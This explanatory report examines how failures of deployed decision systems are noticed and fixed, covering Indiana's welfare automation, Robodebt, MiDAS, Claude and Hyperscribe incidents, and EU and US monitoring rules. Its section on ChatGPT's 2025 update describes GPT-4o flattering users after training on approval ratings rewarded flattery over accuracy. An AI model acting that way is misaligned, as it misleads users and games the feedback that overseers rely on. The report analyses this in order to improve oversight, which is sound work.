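People who give up before they apply never receive a decision, so they won't appear in a failure log or an audit sample. In 2007 Indiana hired IBM to automate much of its welfare offices' work. Online forms and call centres replaced local caseworkers, and applicants faced long waits and less tolerance for mistakes in their paperwork. This wasn't machine learning, but applicants could face the same problems when an agency introduces a model.

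Indiana's automated welfare system reached two-thirds of the state's counties before the state halted the rollout in 2009 because of performance problems. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) used the remaining counties as a comparison group and analysed records covering nearly 3 million benefit recipients. One year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% for food assistance, 24% for cash assistance and 4% for Medicaid.

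These falls are relative to the expected trend, so an agency's own totals may not show them. Suppose enrolment rises from 100,000 to 102,000 in automated counties during a recession, and from 100,000 to 120,000 in the others. If both groups would otherwise have grown equally, automation has left enrolment in the automated counties 15% lower than it would have been, even though the agency sees growth. Wu and Meyer checked that the two groups of counties had followed similar trends before automation, but nobody can verify that the trends would have stayed similar without it.

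An agency can make such a comparison more reliable by introducing a model in stages and choosing the order at random, but no comparison group remains once every office has the model. Indiana's abrupt halt let researchers follow the effects for much longer. Four years after the state dismantled the system, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower than in the others.

The researchers linked the welfare records to tax data, so they could also see who had lost benefits. Among people already receiving benefits, those who dropped out tended to be needier, with lower incomes and more disabilities. Among new applicants, the system mostly deterred less needy people. Averaging the two groups would have hidden the harm to people who already depended on the programmes.

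Small harms spread over many people are hard to see. If a model underpays 50,000 households by $4 a month, together they lose $2.4 million a year, but hardly anyone will appeal over $4. An agency could discover the loss by recalculating the payments for a random sample of households. Rao and colleagues list such harms as a gap in current incident logs, citing a warning that they may be "unobservable at the individual level".

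Added time is another effect that people rarely report. In Korom and colleagues' study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 without it. If that difference applied to all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits, it would total about 23,000 hours a year. Agweyu and colleagues found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may not have lasted.

Administrative records can show that people have disappeared from a programme, but usually not why. An agency could survey a random sample of low-income households, including those that have never applied, and ask those not enrolled why. People often misreport which benefits they receive, so it is better to take enrolment figures from the records and use the survey for the reasons.

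### Practical limits

The organisation that makes a decision often lacks the records that show its effects. A benefits agency knows whose payments it stopped but not who was later evicted, because courts and landlords hold those records. Wu and Meyer could link welfare and tax records only through a restricted research project at the US Census Bureau, and both the Bureau and the state reviewed the results before publication. A private company would find it much harder to link such records.

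Privacy rules also limit what organisations can share. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because times and details of activity can help identify a person. Publishing only broad totals protects people better but can hide harm to a small group. Requiring consent can also reduce the data available for study. Korom and colleagues had to leave out 22% of otherwise eligible visits because the patients hadn't agreed to Penda's general consent form.

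To compare results by ethnicity or disability, a deployer needs to know who belongs to each group, and many deployers don't collect this information. Some could estimate it from names or addresses, but mistakes in the estimates tend to make real differences look smaller. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of one group and 4% of another group of the same size. If the deployer puts a random 20% of each group in the wrong category, the measured rates will be 8.8% and 5.2%, a gap of 3.6 points instead of 6. Asking a sample of people directly would avoid this problem, though some may not answer.

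Deployers should also choose their measures before they see the results. Agweyu and colleagues made nine comparisons of how clinicians handled particular conditions, without correcting for the number of tests. The only statistically significant difference was that clinicians with the tool classified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, 50% compared with 54%. They may have missed people at risk, but the researchers suggest that the tool may have recognised some patients as already having diabetes. With nine comparisons, the difference could also be due to chance.

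The researchers had named treatment failure as their main outcome before the trial, so they couldn't present better notes as the main result. A benefits agency could make a similar commitment before launching a model. For example, it could state that it will measure missed rent after three months and suspend the model if the rate is more than two percentage points higher than in offices without it.

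## Why do warnings often fail to get a model fixed?

Staff may ignore a warning, check it against misleading evidence, misidentify its cause, correct one case without fixing the underlying fault, or never find out whether the repair worked. Even if an agency promises to suspend a model when too many people miss their rent, someone still has to read the figures and act on them.

### A medical-records agent

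Hyperscribe is an AI agent that listens to medical appointments and turns the conversation into entries in the patient's electronic record. Clinicians can type comments on it as they work. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, analysed 107 comments from September to December 2025. The team linked each one to an internal investigation, which could have six outcomes:

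| Outcome | Meaning | Number listed |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement made | Engineers changed the agent's instructions or code | 6 |
| Customer education | The software worked as designed, but the clinician expected something else | 7 |
| Customisation request | One organisation needed its own settings | 4 |
| Feature request | The clinician wanted something new | 2 |
| Customer input requested | The team needed the clinician to clarify the problem | None |
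| Investigation issue created | The problem needed longer research | None |

The published results list only 19 outcomes. Six of these were improvements, equal to 32% of the outcomes but only 6% of the comments, and 26 of the comments included praise. The share of complaints that led to a fix could be higher than either figure, because one improvement can resolve several complaints. The paper doesn't give the number of longer investigations, but its example, data from one patient contaminating another's record, could be far more dangerous than most of the other complaints.

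One group of eight complaints led to a fix. A clinician noticed that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's. Hyperscribe works in four stages and can log each one, so engineers could trace the error to vague instructions in the stage that turns a transcript into actions. They told the agent to distinguish between patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to speech-recognition software that was better at telling speakers apart. Only two more complaints of this kind followed.

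The team also tested each new version on 823 cases before release, which cost about $3,600 each time. The typical score was 83% to 84% for the original and for three versions with revised instructions or data formats. It rose to about 95% only when the team updated the underlying language models, so most of the measured improvement probably didn't come from fixes prompted by clinicians' comments. But the tests covered only written notes, so they couldn't detect problems such as a confusing stop button, which the team redesigned after complaints.

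Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, which Shah and colleagues take as evidence that the loop works. This evidence is weak because the exact percentages would fit as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, and clinicians who disliked the product may have stopped commenting. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

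A small team can read every complaint when there are few of them. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes a four-month trial of a health-data agent in which the developers examined all 14 responses that users rated negatively. Several of the ratings followed requests the agent couldn't carry out, such as adding a user, but others exposed real errors, and the team fixed at least one by refining the agent's instructions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI had to rely much more on aggregate measures.

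### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI had a warning about the excessively flattering version of GPT-4o before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery internally, but its launch process did not test for it.

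The feedback process failed at the verification step. OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company launched the update because of these results, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the update. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. These were early assessments, and neither account measures how much the ratings contributed.

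An invented example shows why feedback stops being an independent check once developers use it as a training target. Suppose people approve of most accurate answers, but flattery makes them more forgiving of inaccurate ones:

| | Plain model | Flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are accurate | 80% | 70% |
| Approval of accurate answers | 90% | 95% |
| Approval of inaccurate answers | 40% | 75% |
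| Overall approval | 80% | 89% |

Before training, approval is a reasonable sign of accuracy, because the plain model's accurate answers get better ratings. Training then rewards anything that raises approval, including flattery. Approval rises by nine points while accuracy falls by ten. An A/B test based on approval would favour the worse model, however many users took part. To detect the decline, the company would need a measure it hadn't used in training, such as fact-checks of a random sample of answers.

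OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users quickly noticed the flattery. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up, but its accounts don't separate the influence of public complaints and internal monitoring.

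The company has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. But testers can be wrong, and a company that blocked every release somebody disliked would release very little. A vague concern is more useful if it leads to a specific test. For example, the team could give both versions of the model the same mistaken opinions from users and count how often each agrees.

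### Three faults in Claude

In early August 2025, users began reporting that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to one model, rising to 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
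| A faulty server setting | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious coding errors | 2 September |
| A compiler error | 25 or 26 August | Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 4 to 12 September |

The feedback process first failed at triage, where Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish the early reports from ordinary variation in feedback. The company didn't open an investigation until late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

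Anthropic's tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects few requests may also barely change an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, but only 40% of those that go to the wrong server. If 0.8% go there, the expected score falls to 79.7%, and chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point. If 16% go there, the expected score is 73.6%, a clear decline, but engineers would see it only if the test questions were routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic now plans to run tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

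When one message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so one person might get a series of poor answers while another had no trouble. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't suggest a single cause.

Diagnosis was also slow because Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, but staff didn't immediately connect the two.

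Anthropic's privacy rules made the fault harder to investigate. They limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. A complaint on social media could therefore alert the company without giving engineers the conversation they needed to reproduce the fault. Removing the limits would speed up diagnosis but expose many unrelated private conversations. Anthropic instead asked users to keep submitting examples and said it would build better tools for investigating them. It marked the problem as resolved on 17 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

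#### A similar problem in 2026

The following spring, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes. As before, the company had trouble separating the first reports from normal variation, and its tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

The first cause was Anthropic's decision on 4 March to reduce the agent's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Internal tests had found only a slight loss of intelligence on most tasks. When users complained, the company first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. It reversed the change on 7 April. The complaints were justified, but engineers looking only for a software bug would not have found this cause.

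The second was a bug introduced on 26 March. The software should have cleared old reasoning once, after a long pause, but it kept clearing it on every turn, which made Claude forgetful. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made the bug hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

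The third was an instruction to write shorter responses. Anthropic released it on 16 April after weeks of internal testing had found no decline in performance. During the investigation, engineers removed instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

These faults show that a company can improve its tests and still depend on users to notice new problems. They differed from the faults of 2025, so they aren't evidence that the earlier repairs had failed. Anthropic credits people who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with helping it find and fix the faults. It plans to have more employees use exactly the same version as the public.

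### Robodebt

Australia's automated Robodebt scheme demanded repayment from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. It used a fixed calculation, not machine learning. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the employment period their employer had reported, often the whole year, unless the person supplied other evidence that officials accepted.

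Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly declares no income while she is unemployed. Her tax record shows $13,000 for the year, which the software divides by 26 to get $500 a fortnight. It therefore counts her as having earned $500 in each fortnight she was unemployed, and may demand some of her benefits back. As with the loan applicant's misread payslip, the income is real but the software assigns it to the wrong period.

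The government had evidence of this problem before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated manually. A summary of the royal commission's report released by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet gives this figure but not the size of the differences. Even so, the finding was a strong reason not to use averages alone. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, also advised that year that the method might not be consistent with the law.

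Staff also warned managers. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, then with more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

By then the public could see the problem. In September 2016 the scheme grew from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averages, according to the commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). News reports described people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of the debts from debt collectors. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point.

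In the public argument, the department said that about 80% of its initial letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. But many of the debts came from the disputed calculation, so neither figure could show how many people had actually been overpaid.

#### What the tribunal decisions showed

People could appeal to an independent tribunal. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 decisions questioning the legal basis for using averages and about 114 accepting averages in the circumstances of the case. As with other appeals, these counts can't show what share of all debts were wrong. The reasons for the decisions mattered more. In March 2017 one tribunal member ruled that the method itself was unlawful, an objection that could apply to anyone whose debt was based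 only on averages.

The department did what the tribunal ordered in each case but did not fix its method, and it kept using averages for everybody else. It justified this by pointing out that some tribunal members had accepted averages. The official in charge of appeals later admitted that she had never read the March 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

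These first-level decisions were private, while decisions at the next level were usually public, so the department avoided attention by not appealing. Kyrou reports that in May 2018 someone advised against challenging one decision because a challenge would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The commission found that this silence shielded the Department of Social Services from bad publicity, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

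The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, also investigated. The commission found that officials in the two departments misled the Ombudsman's office and withheld legal advice. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited the report to defend the scheme.

In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts solely from averages, after its most senior legal adviser concluded that such averages alone couldn't prove a debt. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

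### MiDAS

Michigan's automated system for unemployment benefits, MiDAS, which also didn't use machine learning, decided whether people qualified and whether they had committed fraud. Innocent people were accused of fraud and fined tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). FOX 17 had by then been reporting on the problem for a year.

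The state was too late in verifying the system's findings, saying only in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking them. In April 2016 the state auditor reported that the agency still needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them. An accused person who isn't given a reason doesn't know which fact to dispute.

A review made public in December 2016 found errors in 93% of the fraud cases decided by the computer system, according to the Associated Press (2017). In May 2017 the state was re-examining about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The two percentages cover different sets of cases, so the lower one doesn't show that the system had improved. The agency expected to finish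 by the end of July, so someone wrongly accused in 2013 could have waited more than three years for a correction.

### How long correction took

The companies corrected their faults much faster than the governments did:

| Case | Early warning | Main correction | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Testers' concerns before the April 2025 launch | Return to the old version from 28 April | 4 days from the start of the release |
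| Claude | Users' reports in early August 2025 | Fixes and reversals from 2 to 16 September | 4 to 6 weeks |
| MiDAS | News reports by spring 2015 | Case reviews due to end in July 2017 | Over 2 years |
| Robodebt | Internal analysis in 2014 | End of debts based only on averages in November 2019 | 5 years |

The difference is partly technical, because OpenAI could restore an older model for everyone at once, whereas Michigan had to re-examine thousands of past decisions. Dissatisfied chatbot users can also switch to another product, but people who need welfare benefits usually have no alternative.

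However, the evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic is less complete than the evidence about the government. The two companies chose what to publish about themselves, and companies may be more willing to describe failures they fixed quickly. The royal commission could order the government to produce evidence and obtained more than 958,000 documents. A similar investigation of a company might uncover earlier warnings that its own account leaves out.

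### One case at a time

Robodebt officials had hundreds of chances to notice a pattern in the tribunal decisions. The commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing these decisions, raising important ones with senior officials, or sharing them with the other department. Even suicides that families linked to the scheme led at most to reviews of individual cases, not to a wider review of how the scheme raised debts.

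Handling complaints one at a time can look like good service. Suppose 12 of the 800 applicants wrongly refused because of the bank's payroll fault complained. Staff could correct those 12 cases within a day and report every complaint resolved, while the other 788 people remained wrongly refused. After confirming the first error, staff should search the bank's records for everyone else with the same payroll supplier and pay schedule.

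This remains a problem in Australia. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies that often face tribunal appeals. All were generally committed to sharing what they learned, but most had no agency-wide approach to using it to improve. They made particularly little use of cases they settled before a ruling. An agency that settles its weakest cases early may have few losses on record, even though those settlements contain some of the best evidence about its mistakes.

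### Nobody with the whole picture

Information about a failure is often split between organisations. The Department of Human Services had the complaints and the debt calculations, while the Department of Social Services had more expertise in welfare law. The commission found that Human Services officials were reluctant to share information about the proposal. After lawyers objected to averaging, officials removed explicit references to it from the proposal sent to Cabinet but kept the method.

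Developers and deployers of machine-learning models can have the same problem without any deception. Some companies use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and the routing fault affected requests there too, though far less often. Such a company may hear its customers complain, but only Anthropic knows what has recently changed in its systems. Similarly, a bank that buys a credit model has the payslips and the complaints, while the vendor knows which version introduced a new feature. To match complaints to changes, complaints need to include the time and model version, and the vendor has to tell its customers what it changed.

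Someone also needs the authority to stop the system. In August 2018 a law firm advised the Department of Social Services, in a draft, that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised or acted on it. Human Services had commissioned a report from the consultancy PwC, and the nearly finished report was critical of the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that the head of Human Services had decided not to have the report delivered. The commission recommended that managers have a process for reviewing and answering feedback from frontline staff.

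Naming an owner for each warning would help when people are unsure who is responsible, but it may not help when the owner wants to hide the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct over Robodebt. It found that one had intentionally misled officers of the other department in 2015, and cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. Some warnings therefore need to reach a person or body outside the organisation's chain of command that has the power to obtain the original evidence.

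### When errors save money

An organisation has less reason to look for errors that improve its finances. The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the debts. A wrong debt counted towards that target unless someone overturned it. The commission found that the continued focus on savings meant stopping the scheme was "never an option". Medicare's WISeR pilot pays companies a share of the savings from refusals, which creates a similar risk.

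OpenAI's case shows that the incentive doesn't have to be a direct payment. A company wants its users to be satisfied, and early ratings suggested they were. When users began to complain publicly, the same commercial interest gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw the update.

Such incentives don't prove that anyone deliberately ignored errors, and they can work against an organisation's own interests. Robodebt never achieved the promised savings, and the government had to pay for extra staff, refunds and a legal settlement. One precaution is to leave disputed debts out of the savings figures until an independent reviewer has checked a random sample of them.

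### Checking the repair

In February 2017 the Australian government renamed Robodebt's online system, made it easier to use, and added a manual step before staff could calculate a debt from averages. These changes dealt with some real complaints, but the main error was in the averaging itself. If the department had recalculated a random sample of debts from actual payslips, it would have seen that the error remained.

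A repair can also expose an older fault. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for software that sometimes dropped the most likely next word. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But it had been hiding a deeper error in the compiler, which then began to affect users. Testing for the original symptom under many conditions might have caught this, although the error appeared only with certain settings and could vary even for the same prompt.

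Michigan's fraud software later erred in the opposite direction. A state audit found that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had programmed it incorrectly and set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The agency may have missed the chance to charge another $840 million. In December 2023, the agency said in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that it would replace its "antiquated" technology.

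People are unlikely to appeal a fine that is too small, so a fall in complaints could have made this software look repaired even if it still set some fines too low. After a fix, a deployer should rerun the cases that went wrong and audit a random sample of new decisions for errors in both directions.

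## What do laws and regulators require?

European and US rules require some organisations to monitor their models, report serious harm, explain decisions, hear appeals or publish figures. Each duty produces information that could reveal a failing model. Fewer rules require anyone to analyse this information together. For example, a bank can connect a dozen complaints to one payroll supplier only if it compares them.

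| Signal | Who must act | Trigger | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in use (EU) | Deployers of high-risk AI | Using the system | From December 2027 for lending and benefits |
| Performance data (EU) | Developers of high-risk AI | Putting the system on the market | Throughout its life |
| Incident reports (EU) | Developers of high-risk AI | Serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights | Within 2 to 15 days of learning of it |
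| Explanations (EU) | Deployers of high-risk AI | A request after a harmful decision | No fixed number of days |
| Monitoring and appeals (US) | Federal agencies | Using high-impact AI | In place by April 2026 |
| Denial and appeal rates (US) | Health insurers in federal programmes | Each calendar year | First due 31 March 2026 |
| Device reports (US) | Manufacturers | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | Usually within 30 days |

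### Which EU duties apply now

The EU's AI Act applies most of these duties only to high-risk systems, which include models that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, or that price health insurance. The Act can also cover a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, but not the articles on developers' monitoring (72), incident reports (73), complaints (85) and explanations (86). Those four articles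 have applied since 2 August 2026 under the general timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the same date for Articles 72 and 73 for AI in regulated products.

In practice, these articles may cover few systems for now, because the postponed part also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A credit model launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, and so could new copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

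The exemption could discourage repairs. A bank whose old model is failing might put off a redesign because the new version would have to meet every high-risk requirement.

### Monitoring by deployers and developers

Article 26 will require a deployer to monitor a high-risk system according to the developer's instructions and pass relevant information to the developer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though the evidence on operators suggests this alone won't catch most mistakes. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities.

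This should reveal the payroll fault in the earlier loan example if the instructions require the bank to compare recorded incomes with a sample of payslips, but probably won't if they only require it to watch for unusual scores. A bank can also meet the monitoring duty by following existing EU rules on the internal governance of financial firms, which weren't written to catch misread payslips.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That would be long enough to investigate a 101-day fault like the one in the earlier example. But a loan may take a year to go bad, and by then a deployer that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the log of the decision. The duty to keep logs also doesn't require deployers to search them for patterns.

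Article 72 requires developers to collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. This is the Act's clearest duty to look at many cases together. But developers depend on deployers for much of this data, and Article 26 doesn't require a deployer such as a bank to forward every complaint or override.

The original Act required the European Commission to write a binding template for developers' monitoring plans. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that companies can adapt monitoring to their own organisation. This is sensible for companies that make very different products, but one developer could plan regular audits of random cases while another relies on customer complaints, and a regulator would find it hard to compare their results.

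The amendment removed one obstacle to finding errors that mainly affect a particular group. Deployers may now use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the new provision expressly does not oblige them to do so.

#### US federal agencies

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) covers federal agencies' use of high-impact AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met a set of minimum practices. These include:

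- ongoing monitoring, with periodic human review, for changes in performance and harmful effects;
- human oversight by trained staff;
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Rao and colleagues attribute federal agencies' continuous monitoring requirements to memorandum M-25-21. In their report, published a month before the memorandum's deadline, they describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring as "nascent". Agencies therefore had to document their monitoring before experts had agreed how to do it, and an agency could satisfy the memorandum with a process that would miss most errors.

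The existence of these practices is weak evidence of compliance. Veterans Affairs, for example, has human decision-makers, quality reviews and appeals for disability claims, but its published figures aren't enough to confirm or refute employees' complaints about its claims tool. An agency could provide much better evidence by publishing how many outputs it reviewed, how it chose them and how many were wrong.

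### Reports of serious incidents

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The developer generally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers that identify a serious incident will have to tell the developer immediately.

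These deadlines start only when somebody notices the incident, so they don't help to find a silent failure, though they can speed up the response once someone finds it. Many harmful errors also fall below the reporting threshold. The payroll fault led the bank to wrongly refuse 800 people, but none died or was seriously injured. The developer would probably have to report the fault only if the refusals broke a law protecting fundamental rights, for instance because most people with fortnightly pay belonged to one ethnic group. The bank could discover that only by analysing the refusals together.

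Companies also lack final official guidance on which cases count. The Commission consulted on a draft in September 2025, after the deadline for the final version. It still hadn't published the final version when the amendment came out in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries to which a medical device may have contributed, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals have similar duties for deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors and patients can choose whether to report. Manufacturers must also investigate complaints and look for recurring quality problems, which requires some analysis of complaints together.

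This system works best for failures that people can see. A nurse will notice if a pump stops, but if software misses a tumour on a scan, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and nobody may connect it with the software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports about AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. It found that the FDA's database was missing a lot of data, with some columns entirely empty, and that entries were often vague or misleading. The reports didn't cover the data developers used to train and test the models, although unrepresentative data can be one of the main risks.

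*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.2% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by July 2023 had reports of adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. At least a tenth of the recalled devices therefore had no reported adverse event, so some problems must have been found in other ways. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI, perhaps because the AI devices are safer or because their failures are harder to recognise.

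The FDA can order studies of some devices after they reach the market, but it doesn't routinely require one for every AI device. Monitoring is mostly up to the manufacturer, and *The illusion of safety* argues that outsiders can see too little of how manufacturers do it. The FDA, with Canadian and British regulators, published nonbinding principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021 that include monitoring after deployment. The FDA also lets manufacturers seek approval in advance for specified updates to a model, as *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* explains. This can get a repair to patients sooner, but it makes monitoring more important, because an approved update can also introduce a fault.

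In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties.

#### Where the 9% figure comes from

Researchers read the FDA's public approval summaries for 692 AI devices from 1995 to 2023 and found that 62 of the summaries (9%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after approval. Dolin and colleagues cite this review for their figure that 9% of AI health tools have a surveillance plan. People often take this figure as a reason to think that almost nobody monitors these devices, but the review measured only how many summaries contained such a study.

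The figure is better evidence of how little the public can find out than of how much monitoring takes place. A manufacturer can monitor its device without mentioning this in its approval summary, which mainly covers evidence from before approval, so the figure doesn't show that 91% of devices go unmonitored. It also doesn't show that the 62 studies took place or could have detected a failing model. The FDA has now cleared 1,357 AI devices, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, so about half of them are too recent to be in the review.

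### Complaints, explanations and appeals

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the national authority that supervises the system. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act doesn't promise complainants a new decision in their own case. An applicant whom a system wrongly refused may also struggle to show grounds for a complaint, since a wrong refusal doesn't necessarily breach the Act. Some countries were slow to set up an authority. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, only a limited number had told the Commission which authority to contact by summer 2026.

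Article 86 could be more useful to her. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the bank replies that it refused her because her monthly income was 1,477, she can spot the mistake, but if it replies that her debts were too high for her income, she may assume that the bank is strict. How useful this right is depends on whether "main elements" includes the figures the bank used, and on whether people know they can ask.

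Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but not a right to appeal, although EU data-protection law lets them contest some fully automated decisions. Article 86 also doesn't require the bank to count how many explanations led someone to find an error. M-25-21 requires agencies to offer appeals for high-impact AI, but not to check whether successful appeals have a common cause. An agency could therefore correct each decision separately and never look for a shared cause, as happened with Robodebt.

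### Published denial and appeal rates

A 2024 US regulation requires insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federal insurance marketplace to publish yearly figures on prior authorisation. They must post the percentages of requests they approved and denied, the percentage of standard requests approved after appeal, and their average and median response times. KFF says the requirement is meant to make insurers accountable and help people choose a plan.

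The figures are too broad to reveal most failures because insurers don't have to break them down by service. If an insurer receives a million requests a year and normally denies 12%, a faulty model that wrongly denies 2,000 more requests for one kind of therapy would raise the published denial rate only to 12.2%. The figures also arrive late, so a fault that began in January 2025 would first affect a published rate in March 2026.

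An insurer's denial rate can even rise when it denies fewer requests. Some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. Suppose these doctors send 900 of an insurer's 1,000 requests and get 18 denials, while the other doctors send 100 and get 30. Exempting the first group cuts the number of denials from 48 to 30 but raises the denial rate from 4.8% to 30%.

If an insurer doesn't report the number of appeals, a 0% success rate could mean that it rejected a thousand appeals or received none. In July 2026 the government said it expected insurers to include the counts. A proposed rule would make them compulsory but still wouldn't require figures for each service. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI, which would at least let researchers compare those decisions with others.

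Regulators can use better data to change the rules, as Massachusetts did. In 2025 the state made insurers submit counts for each type of service. It then banned prior authorisation for a range of services, including some with many requests and high approval rates. The same data could reveal a sudden rise in denials for one service, which might indicate a faulty model, although the state wasn't looking for that.

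### Cost and over-reporting

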